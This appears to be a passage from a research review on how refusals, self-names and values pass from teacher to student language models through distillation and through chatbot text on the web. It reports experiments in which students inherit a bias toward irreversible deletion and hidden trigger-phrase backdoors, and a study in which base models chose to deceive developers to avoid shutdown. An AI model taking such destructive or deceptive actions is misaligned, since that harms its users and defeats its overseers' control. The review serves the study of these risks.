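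Fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusals by itself, as the experiments with Dolly showed, but that can't explain these results. Students trained on the unsteered teachers' answers to the same prompts stayed at 2% and 6%, so the difference came from which teacher wrote the answers. The study tested only the loss of refusals, so it doesn't show whether harmless answers from a cautious teacher would make a student more likely to refuse.

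### Agents that learn to delete things

An agent is a model that acts by using tools, such as commands that move or delete files. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never called for deletion. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest.

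The students faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. A student that began as the same Llama model chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs.

Part of this increase came from the teacher's very short plans, which taught students to commit to an action immediately, rather than from its preference for deletion. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. Its students chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

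In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands were executed. Students of the biased teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for students of the reversible-action teacher and 6.4% for the untrained model.

The evidence across model families is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but in one of three runs its rate fell to 3.6%.

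The filtering may have helped pass on the bias. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the comparison teachers' plans, so the mix of remaining tasks could reflect the teacher's bias. An AI auditor that checked each plan individually found only one more to remove out of 1,200. Selection can't fully explain the result, because larger models passed on the behavior even when the filter kept most of their plans. Still, deleting a teacher's refusals also changes which topics remain in a dataset, and checking examples individually would miss that change.

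### Hidden triggers

A tendency that appears only under certain conditions is harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase. The teacher learned this behavior to varying degrees, but none of its students did.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested triggered refusals. Their Qwen and Gemma teacher models refused at least 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and answered other prompts normally. Student models from the same two families trained on number lists or on answers to ordinary questions, without any triggers.

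Students that saw only the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. Students that matched the teachers' token probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and up to 85.5%. Outsiders normally get only text from closed models, which gives them some protection against inheriting hidden triggers.

Knowledge passed through text more easily. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, a small Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number lists from a teacher that had been trained on the test's training questions. It scored 47.4% after training on lists from an ordinary teacher. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once.

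Results on triggers are mixed, as *Beyond Owls* reports that triggered behavior can pass through sampled text when teacher and student are the same model. The contrast with steering is still plausible, because steering changes every answer a teacher writes, including harmless ones, while a trigger leaves nearly all of them unchanged. Ordinary refusals are similar to triggered behavior because they appear mainly when someone asks for something dangerous. A general attitude, such as a willingness to accept risks, can affect the wording of any answer, so it may reach a student more easily than a specific rule about which requests to decline.

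### Ordinary commercial teachers

Researchers altered these teachers on purpose, often to opposite extremes. The experiments therefore don't show how much an ordinary commercial teacher passes on, since Claude and GPT probably differ less in their attitude to harm than two models trained to disagree about it.

Tang and Yen's results for the two original teachers hint that a teacher's attitude to risk may pass to its students. Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and Mistral-Small in 36.8%. All three students avoided harm 14 to 19 percentage points more often after training on Qwen3's answers than after training on Mistral-Small's. But with only two teachers, the students' order could easily match the teachers' by chance, and the teachers' answers differed in many ways besides any attitude to risk.

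The students also didn't always become more like their teachers. Qwen2.5-7B began at 35.3%, close to the original Mistral-Small, but training on that model's answers lowered it to 26.6%.

Rewriting by unaltered models produced a 33-point difference in harm avoidance, larger than any gap between students of the opposed teachers. The Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points from where it had started when Ministral rewrote the original Qwen3 teacher's answers, and rose by 18.6 points when Granite rewrote them. Yet Granite itself avoided harm less often than the untrained Qwen student did, so harmless text from an ordinary model can change a student's behavior considerably without making it resemble the model that wrote the text.

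## Tracing refusals in models with known training data

In 2024, interpretability researchers sent 100 harmful requests to three base models and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't declining everything. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so they probably missed some unusually worded refusals.

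### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

The oldest of the three, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements. Vicuna, its chat version, was trained on ChatGPT conversations and gave long, moralizing explanations. The other two base models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. A model can therefore start refusing without any ChatGPT text, but the familiar chatbot wording may depend on such text.

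The researchers also compared the models internally by taking the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, from each chat model and applying it to the matching base model. Adding it made the base models refuse far more often. Removing it from Gemma and Qwen almost ended their refusals. In these two families, later training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

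*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had found something similar, though it assumed that base models don't refuse. Base models' activations lined up with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. The paper concludes that safety training reuses a distinction learned in pre-training.

In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the refusal direction barely changed how often the model refused. Adding LLaMA 1's own direction often produced replies that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may have given it a partly new way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, so its limited ability could also explain the difference.

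Readers objected that nobody outside the companies knows what Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained on. Alibaba's report on the next generation, Qwen2, says its pre-training data included text generated by earlier Qwen models, as well as instructions with answers. Google says it filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data to reduce unsafe text. Either company's practices could make a base model more cautious. ChatGPT text on the web is only one possible source of these models' refusals, and without the data nobody can say how much it contributed.

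One of the researchers then tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020 that can't contain ChatGPT text because it predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a chat with an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, although the description doesn't mention refusing. In many of these refusals, Pythia wrote that it didn't understand or couldn't help, and it often wrote nonsense.

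This is the clearest evidence that a model can refuse without being trained on a chatbot's outputs. One suggested explanation is that people online often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that", usually because they don't know the answer. A model trained on enough of these replies may predict one when a request looks difficult or unwelcome.

Later work confirms that base models refuse, but it mostly studies models whose training data is secret. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B. In each model, they found a small set of internal units, less than 1% of those examined, that refused every harmful request when working alone. Switching off this set ended the model's refusals. Because the search used example refusals to choose the units, the result shows that a base model contains parts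 that can produce refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses them.

Not every base model released well after ChatGPT refuses often. In a replication, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested successive versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model with open training data, on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, while every version from supervised fine-tuning onward refused nearly all the prompts. OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than most of the other models, and the studies used different prompts, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

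### What open-data projects publish

Pythia's data is public, but Pythia has had no assistant training, so it can't show where a finished chatbot's refusals come from. Tracing those refusals requires a model whose post-training data is also public. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes this data for its OLMo models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute released the second generation with its weights, full training data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

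The third generation goes further. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a release that covers every stage:

- **Pre-training:** a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific papers and code.
- **Midtraining:** 100 billion tokens chosen to improve math, coding, general knowledge and reasoning.
- **Long documents:** another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size.
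- **Post-training:** the prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the tasks for reinforcement learning.

The institute also published the larger data pools it selected from, including 9 trillion tokens for pre-training, so researchers can check what it left out. Ettinger and colleagues count Switzerland's Apertus, Stanford's Marin and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open too, and list Hugging Face's SmolLM3 among models with open pre-training recipes.

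Only part of the training data for Tülu 3, an Allen Institute model, is public. Its developers released the post-training data, but they started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data is not public. If Tülu 3 refuses a request that appears nowhere in its public data, the behavior may have come from Llama.

Even partial openness helps researchers check other methods. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that prompts a model to find which topics it refuses to discuss. For most models, nobody outside the company has a correct list to check the results against. For Tülu 3, the researchers could check the results against its safety data, and the program found 31 of 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. They then used it on models with undisclosed data, including a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

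Researchers have trouble explaining a model's refusals when they don't know what data it was trained on. In *Refuse without Refusal*, one of Mistral's chat models answered about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The researchers couldn't tell why, because Mistral had not disclosed the model's safety training. They based their main analysis on models they had tuned themselves.

### Who wrote the safety data

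Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use prompts from the same three safety datasets. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows how many prompts from each dataset went into supervised fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Kind of prompt | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | Requests to decline or question, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones | 10,983 | 10,227 | 10,957 |
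| WildJailbreak | Direct requests and jailbreaks, both harmful and harmless | 50,000 | 41,100 | 49,965 |
| WildGuardMix | A similar range, plus real users' messages and prompts by paid annotators | 50,000 | 38,315 | 49,373 |
| Share of all fine-tuning prompts | | 12% | 4% | 5% |

People wrote some of the prompts. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced WildGuardMix, lists four sources for its training set: machine-written direct requests, machine-written jailbreaks, real conversations with chatbots, and existing data from annotators. Tülu 3's developers took the prompts for its overall safety data from existing datasets or generated them with OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). OpenAI's models therefore influenced which dangerous requests Tülu 3 was trained on and how it learned to answer them.

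Tülu 3's developers generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it. If a prompt had no answer, or had one from a weaker model, they used GPT-4o to write a new one. The Tülu 3 report gives WildGuardMix as an example of a dataset with weaker answers. More than half of the items in WildGuardMix's original training set were prompts with no answer. GPT-4o is therefore the documented teacher for many of Tülu 3's refusals.

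Olmo 3 has a more complicated lineage:

| Version and stage | Author of the safety answers |
|---|---|
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1, which wrote both the reasoning and the answers |
| Think, preference training | Qwen3 32B for the better answers, Qwen3 0.6B for the worse ones |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | Existing answers, with those by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced by GPT-4.1's |
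| Instruct, preference training | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B for some pairs, and a pool of models graded by a GPT model for others |

Ettinger and colleagues do not break down the Instruct replacements by dataset, so a given refusal could come from GPT-4.1 or be an older answer that the developers kept. Either way, an OpenAI model probably generated most of the refusals. The Instruct version also started from the Think version's fine-tuned weights instead of the base model, so it had already been trained on R1's refusals.

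Models with fully public training data can still inherit behavior from closed ones. The refusals that Olmo 3 Instruct learned from are public, but GPT-4.1 wrote them, and people outside OpenAI can't see why it wrote them that way. Olmo 3 Think learned from R1 and Qwen3, which have open weights, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not released the data used to train them. R1 may have learned from text written by OpenAI's models, so Olmo 3 Think may have inherited some of their habits indirectly, and its public data isn't enough to tell whether it did.

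Asking these models who made them would reveal little of this. The Tülu 3 team removed answers that mentioned models or their developers, and filtered every dataset for keywords such as "OpenAI". The Olmo 3 team removed mentions of other developers and added a small set of prompts about Olmo's own identity. As in the Northfield example, both teams removed the names but kept the refusals.

For the safety experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, researchers started with a general collection that included ShareGPT conversations and GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's tasks. They deleted replies containing stock phrases such as "I apologize, but" so that the model wouldn't learn contradictory refusals, and then trained it on the new safety data. Tülu 3's developers left out ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to let their conversations be used for training.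 They instead used 100,000 GPT-4 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. This made the data's legal origin clearer, but the answers still came from OpenAI's models.

### Refusals in Olmo 3's base model

Olmo 3 also trains on closed models' text before post-training. Its midtraining mix contains about 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, including examples that the Tülu 3 team had created and later dropped. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the chat markers in this data with blank lines between messages. They give only a total, so the number of refusals is unclear, but safety prompts made up 12% of the version used to train Tülu 3.

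Other parts of the mix also come from closed models. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning for math and programming problems, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into quiz questions, and another dataset contains reasoning by Google's Gemini. Olmo 3's developers call the resulting model a base model because its assistant training comes later. But if it refuses a dangerous request, the refusal could come from GPT-4o's answers in the midtraining data.

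The objection to the 2024 experiment, that a "base" model may have already seen chatbot-style answers, thus applies to Olmo 3 as well, but anyone can check Olmo 3's training data for such answers. Researchers who want a cleaner starting point can use a checkpoint saved before midtraining, though the web pages it was trained on may still contain some chatbot text.

### Searching the training data

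A corpus of several trillion tokens is too large to read through for every search, so Infini-gram, a search system for such corpora, uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the program compares the phrase with the text at the middle of the list, rules out one half, and repeats with the other. With 6 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps, because each step halves the number of positions left to search.

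The Allen Institute built a tracing tool on this system, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced as a way to link a model's output to its training text. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for maximal spans in the model's answer. These are passages that appear word for word in the training data and would no longer match if they were any longer.
2. It retrieves training documents that contain those spans.
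3. It ranks the documents with a formula called BM25, which favors documents that share many words with the answer, especially rare ones.

Suppose an OLMo model gave the invented Northfield chatbot's reply: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is illegal." The first sentence would probably match many training examples, which would show that the wording is common but not which examples the model learned it from. The second sentence might match a few documents, perhaps including a legal advice page written by a person. The tool could miss training examples that gave the same reason in other words.

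Rewording can make a text's source harder to trace, as tests on computer code show. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports an experiment that renamed the variables in code snippets and then tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the right source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each renamed variable broke the match and left short fragments that many other documents also contained.

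Refusals are likely to cause the same problem, because models don't just repeat their training examples. Labunets chose sets of harmful prompts for which the refusals in WildJailbreak began in many ways. OLMo 2's refusals of the same prompts began in much less varied ways. An exact search would link many of these refusals to the same few phrases, even if the model had learned when to refuse from a wider range of examples.

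Corpus search is therefore best at tracing the wording of a refusal and fairly good at tracing a specific reason or a company's name. It is worst at tracing the decision to refuse, which may come from thousands of examples that share no sentences with the answer.

### What shows that the text caused the refusal

Finding a model's refusal in its training data proves that the text was there, but the model might have refused in the same way without it. Finding no match doesn't prove much either. Someone who searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's found none, yet Pythia still produced them. To show that particular text causes a refusal, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

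When the Tülu 3 team left the three safety datasets out of supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the safety examples, many of them written by GPT-4o, made the model safer. But the team removed the examples without replacing them with answers by people or another model, so the result doesn't show whether it mattered that GPT-4o wrote many of them.

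The score of 74.7 is also well above zero. Some of the remaining safety may come from Llama 3.1's pre-training, and some from refusals in Tülu 3's other data, possibly including WildChat, which contains GPT-4's replies to all kinds of users. But when the team left out WildChat and kept the safety datasets, the score rose slightly, to 95.2. Any refusals in WildChat evidently added little once the model had the safety datasets.

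Changes to pre-training data can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks before any fine-tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added regular reflections on safety during pre-training and tested the resulting base models with jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, 2.9% against a model trained with the reflections, and 1.0% against a variant called SRP-Hint. A base model's caution can therefore come from data its developer added on purpose, which makes refusals harder to interpret in base models whose training data is secret.

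Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions in each run, but varied the number of different opening words across the refusals from one to 16. He stopped each run once the model refused about 60% of the time, then removed its refusal direction. Models trained on more varied openings still refused more often afterward. If a teacher model begins nearly every refusal with "I'm sorry", its students may learn refusals that are easier to remove, as well as learning to apologize. Labunets tested only one small model, using refusals he had collected himself.

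The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 allow a rough comparison of teacher models. They were trained on mostly the same safety prompts, but R1 wrote the answers for Think, and mainly OpenAI's models wrote them for Instruct. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Think version scored 65.8 on the developers' safety tests and the Instruct version scored 89.5. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang, Loye and colleagues that R1's indecisive reasoning makes poor safety training data. However, the Instruct version doesn't write out its reasoning, had about 20,000 more safety examples, and had already been trained on R1's answers. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

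## Experiments that separate inheritance from convergent training

An open model that refuses like Claude may have learned from Claude's answers in post-training or from Claude's text on the web. Its developer may also have taught it the same behavior independently. Examining the finished model rarely shows which explanation is right, so researchers have begun to change one part of the training data at a time and observe the effect. They have made the most progress in explaining the names that models give themselves, but most of the comparisons needed to explain refusals are missing.

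### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree about what would happen if someone repeated a model's training with different data:

| Change to the training data | If the cause is distillation | If the cause is web leakage | If the cause is convergent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers replace the teacher's | The resemblance shrinks | It remains | It remains, if the people follow similar guidelines |
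| Another closed model's answers replace the teacher's | The student resembles the new teacher | It still resembles the chatbots most common on the web | It still resembles most chatbots about equally |
| Pre-training data contains no chatbot text | The resemblance remains | It disappears | It remains |

If web leakage is the cause, famous chatbots should also have more influence than obscure ones, and the effect should vary with language. In *who do llms self identify as*, for example, Qwen2.5 models often got their own name wrong in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Alibaba probably taught them their name most thoroughly in Chinese.

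Convergent training predicts agreement on obvious refusals, but not on arbitrary details such as an unusual phrase.

Two causes can also work together. A teacher's answers might never mention its name, but their style might resemble text that appeared next to that name on web pages in the student's pre-training data. The student would then learn to use the name only if it was trained on both the answers and those pages.

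### A thousand everyday answers

A July 2026 experiment tested this possibility. The researchers started with No Robots, a public dataset of everyday requests with human-written answers. They had six models answer the same requests: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They then removed examples that mentioned AI models or their developers and kept 1,000 answers from each source.

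They fine-tuned separate copies of nine base models and ten chat models on these answers. They then asked each copy 22 questions, eight times each, about its identity, such as "who do you work for lol". GPT-4.1-mini recorded which name or company each answer gave.

The human-written answers served as the control. Any fine-tuning on requests and answers teaches a base model to act more like an assistant, and that alone might lead it to call itself ChatGPT. If training on human-written answers produces the same change, the teacher model didn't cause it.

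The researchers reported these results for the base version of OLMo-3-32B:

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Called itself GPT | Called itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People's | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 70.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | Not reported | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's | Not reported | 54.0% |

Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of GPT claims by 44.9 percentage points, from 25.6% to 70.5%. Training on human-written answers, the control, raised it by 19.9 points, so the remaining 25 points are due to GPT-4o.

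The answers written by people made OLMo name some AI model more often, in 62.5% of samples instead of 50.0%, and raised GPT's share of those names from 51.1% to 72.7%. If GPT's share had stayed at 51.1%, OLMo would have called itself GPT in about 32% of samples (62.5% × 51.1%), so most of the increase came from choosing GPT over other names.

OLMo must have learned to associate assistants with GPT before this fine-tuning. Web leakage is one likely source. Another may be the midtraining data, in which Olmo 3's developers deliberately included answers by OpenAI's models. The control measures everything OLMo had already learned, including from sources other than web leakage.

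Training OLMo on human answers barely changed how often it called itself Claude, while training it on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the rate to 52.8%. Using Claude's answers instead of human ones therefore added 50 percentage points, although none of the training answers mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on what OLMo called itself.

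The researchers trained each version only once and didn't try different training settings. Each rate comes from 176 answers to only 22 questions. If a model always answered a given question the same way, the standard error (the typical size of chance error) would be about 14 points for the 25-point GPT difference and 11 for the 50-point Claude difference. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the Claude result. The GPT result is weaker on its own, but almost all the other base models changed in the same direction.

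### Names learned in pre-training

The experiment's results depended on the age of the student's pre-training data. Training on GPT-4o's answers made every base model call itself GPT significantly more often, except Pythia, whose data predates ChatGPT. Training on Claude's answers changed what models called themselves only if they were newer than an early OLMo, and training on Gemini's answers had a clear effect only on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Larger models also showed stronger effects than smaller ones from the same family, so the trend may partly arise because newer models learn better.

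The researchers used Infini-gram to count AI model names in public pre-training datasets. Olmo 3's data contained 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of about 950 to 1. This may be why training on DeepSeek's answers had little effect on the name OLMo uses for itself. Counts for Claude and Gemini are less reliable because those words also appear in unrelated text, such as writing about paintings and galaxies.

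The version names that students gave also suggest that they learned those names in pre-training. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, one Qwen model introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students generally named models that were older and more widely discussed than their teachers. Newer teachers tended to have less influence, perhaps because their writing differs more from the chatbot text in the students' pre-training data.

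Distillation and web leakage therefore seem to work together to produce wrong names. A laboratory could delete every mention of Claude from Claude's answers, train a model on them, and still end up with a model that calls itself Claude. A wrong name doesn't show that the laboratory left the name in its training data, or even that it was careless.

Among the chat models, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen 3.5 model changed the most. A developer's own training about its model's name can suppress the effect.

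### Style and authorship

To test whether students were responding to style, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting. For example, a list of places became a few sentences like "Brazil have many cities." They then trained the three chat models that had responded most strongly to the original answers.

The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two models, but in DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 points remained. The teacher's choice of content may have mattered for that model, or the rewriting may have left a subtler trace of Claude's style.

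An August 2026 follow-up, *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, imitate one another. The researchers either told the teacher which model to imitate or showed it three sample answers without naming the model that wrote them. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen 3.5 base model on the imitations.

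The students picked up some of the imitated model's style, and a classifier's score for that model rose by an average of 10.6 points on their writing. But they called themselves by that model's name only 0.3 points more often (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). They still used the real teacher's name 17.7 points more often than students trained on answers written by people.

The imitation was only partial, and the classifier still gave the real teacher the highest score in 35 of 36 comparisons, so the teacher's remaining style could explain this result. The caveman rewriting was far more drastic. Together, the two experiments suggest that light restyling leaves enough of the teacher's writing for the student to detect, although neither shows which features matter.

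The follow-up partly confirms the July results. Across nine teacher-student pairs, the two sets of name changes had a correlation of 0.825. But GPT-4o's answers lowered the Qwen model's rate of claiming to be GPT by 25 points, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The control also had a problem, because training on people's answers made all three students less likely to give their own names, while training on AI-written answers preserved those names better. If GPT-OSS calls itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than on people's, part of the difference may come from retaining more of its original training from OpenAI. This matters less for base models that never had a name of their own.

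### A name without the teacher's views

A student model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting its opinions. In the July experiment, Alibaba's chat model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B called itself Claude in 0.6% of samples before training, 4.0% after training on people's answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's. The researchers then asked the Claude-trained version 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each.

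The retrained Qwen model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o hedged every time. Changing the model's name was not enough to change its positions. The training answers covered everyday requests, so the result doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's political answers.

*does distilling claude carry the persona with it* describes a simpler test, in which researchers told seven models "You are Claude" without retraining them. GLM 5.2 then openly answered 85% of sensitive questions about China, up from 17%. The Qwen model in this test answered none openly under any name. Other descriptions of GLM as a Western laboratory's model also raised its rate, to between 62% and 81%, so it may have been responding mainly to the developer's supposed location.

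The same test offers some evidence for convergent training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten initial trials. In scenarios that offered it a reward for lying, it lied only about 1% of the time, much like Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5.2 also almost never lied, so this similarity isn't evidence that K3 inherited its honesty from Claude in particular.

Claude introduced 88% of its honest answers with wording such as "I want to be direct with you", while GPT-5.2 never did. Kimi used such wording in 11% of its answers. The test therefore doesn't show whether Kimi's honesty came from training goals that all three developers share, or from Claude's answers followed by further training that changed the wording. When the researchers repeated the name questions three days later, Kimi no longer called itself Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had changed its service.

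### Varying both stages of training

A fuller experiment would vary pre-training and post-training separately. Researchers would train two base models on the same web data, but remove chatbot text from the data for one of them. They would then fine-tune copies of each on answers from a closed teacher model, from people, or from the base model itself.

All the answers would respond to the same requests, including dangerous ones. The people writing answers would follow guidelines drafted without reference to the teacher's refusals. For the third set, each base model would write its own answers after seeing a few examples written by people.

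This gives six combinations. The table uses invented numbers for the share of a student's refusals that contain the teacher's favorite apology:

| Pre-training data | Model's own answers | People's answers | Closed teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chatbot text | 2% | 5% | 45% |
| With chatbot text | 20% | 15% | 80% |

In the upper row, a model trained on people's answers gives the apology 5% of the time. Its training data included no chatbot text, so this rate is the baseline for convergent training. Adding chatbot text to pre-training raises the rate to 15%, so web leakage contributes 10 points. Replacing people's answers with the teacher's, again with no chatbot text in pre-training, raises the rate from 5% to 45%, so distillation contributes 40 points.

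If these contributions simply added up, the student with both influences would use the apology 55% of the time (5 + 10 + 40). The actual figure in the example is 80%, so another 25 points appear only when both influences are present. This is the interaction:

$$I=(y_{T,1}-y_{P,1})-(y_{T,0}-y_{P,0})$$

Here *y* is the measured rate, *T* and *P* stand for the teacher's and people's answers, and 1 and 0 stand for pre-training with and without chatbot text. The example gives (80 − 15) − (45 − 5) = 25.

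The column for the model's own answers measures the effect of leaked text when no one else supplies new answers. In the example, adding chatbot text raises this column by 18 points, from 2% to 20%. With people's answers, the increase is only 10 points, because their wording partly replaces the leaked wording.

Researchers would need to repeat the calculation for each kind of behavior. These figures are also invented:

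| Behavior | Convergent baseline | Web leakage | Distillation | Interaction | Student with both influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the teacher's name, which the answers never mention | 0 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 50% |
| Uses the teacher's refusal wording | 5 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 80% |
| Refuses the dangerous requests the teacher refuses | 80 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 90% |
| Makes the teacher's choice in dilemmas about values | 60 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

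An outsider who examines a finished model sees only the last column. In this example, the student matches 90% of the teacher's refusals, but 80 of those 90 points would have appeared without any chatbot text. The student matches the teacher's wording less often, but far more of that match comes from the teacher. For the dilemmas, if each has two options, a student choosing at random would agree with the teacher half the time, so the baseline of 60 overstates convergence.

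This calculation can mislead because refusal rates can't exceed 100%. If the baseline is 80%, two influences that each add 15 points alone can't add 30 together, so the interaction will be negative even if neither weakens the other. Tests should therefore include borderline requests that models refuse only some of the time.

Random variation also affects the interaction more than a single comparison. If each of the four rates has an independent standard error of 4 points, the interaction has a standard error of 8 points. Researchers would probably need to train several copies in each combination, because Tang and Yen's repeated runs gave different results.

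### Experiments on pre-training

No published experiment appears to cover all six combinations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to producing the necessary pair of base models. They trained two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary web data and the other on data without most discussion of AI. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid a shutdown.

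The model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. The researchers then gave both models the same post-training, using Olmo 3's conversations, and report that the effects of pre-training weakened but persisted.

This is direct evidence that web text can affect a model's values. However, the filter removed news, fiction and research about AI as well as chatbot conversations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of chatbots' answers leaking into web text. The researchers also trained each base model only once, and they used only one set of post-training answers, so they could estimate the effect of pre-training but not the effect of the teacher or how the two interact.

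In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B on each of two collections of instructions, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number.

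Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, both low enough that neither grouping is tight. Pre-training also mattered more than fine-tuning data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

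The two base models differ in design as well as in pre-training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chatbot text. It still suggests that pre-training may affect judgments more than it affects writing style, which mostly followed the fine-tuning data in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

The cleanest pre-training data comes from before computers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later text slipped through, so the model knows about the United Nations. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on current web data, and released it for controlled comparison, according to its model page (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*).

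Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data and built talkie's first training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers, and an earlier, smaller version of talkie began to answer in the style of online lists. It apparently picked up this modern habit from Claude's grades, since its historical text could hardly have supplied it. The two base models could be useful for studying names and refusal wording, but they differ by almost a century of language and knowledge as well as in their exposure to chatbot text.

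### Experiments on the source of the answers

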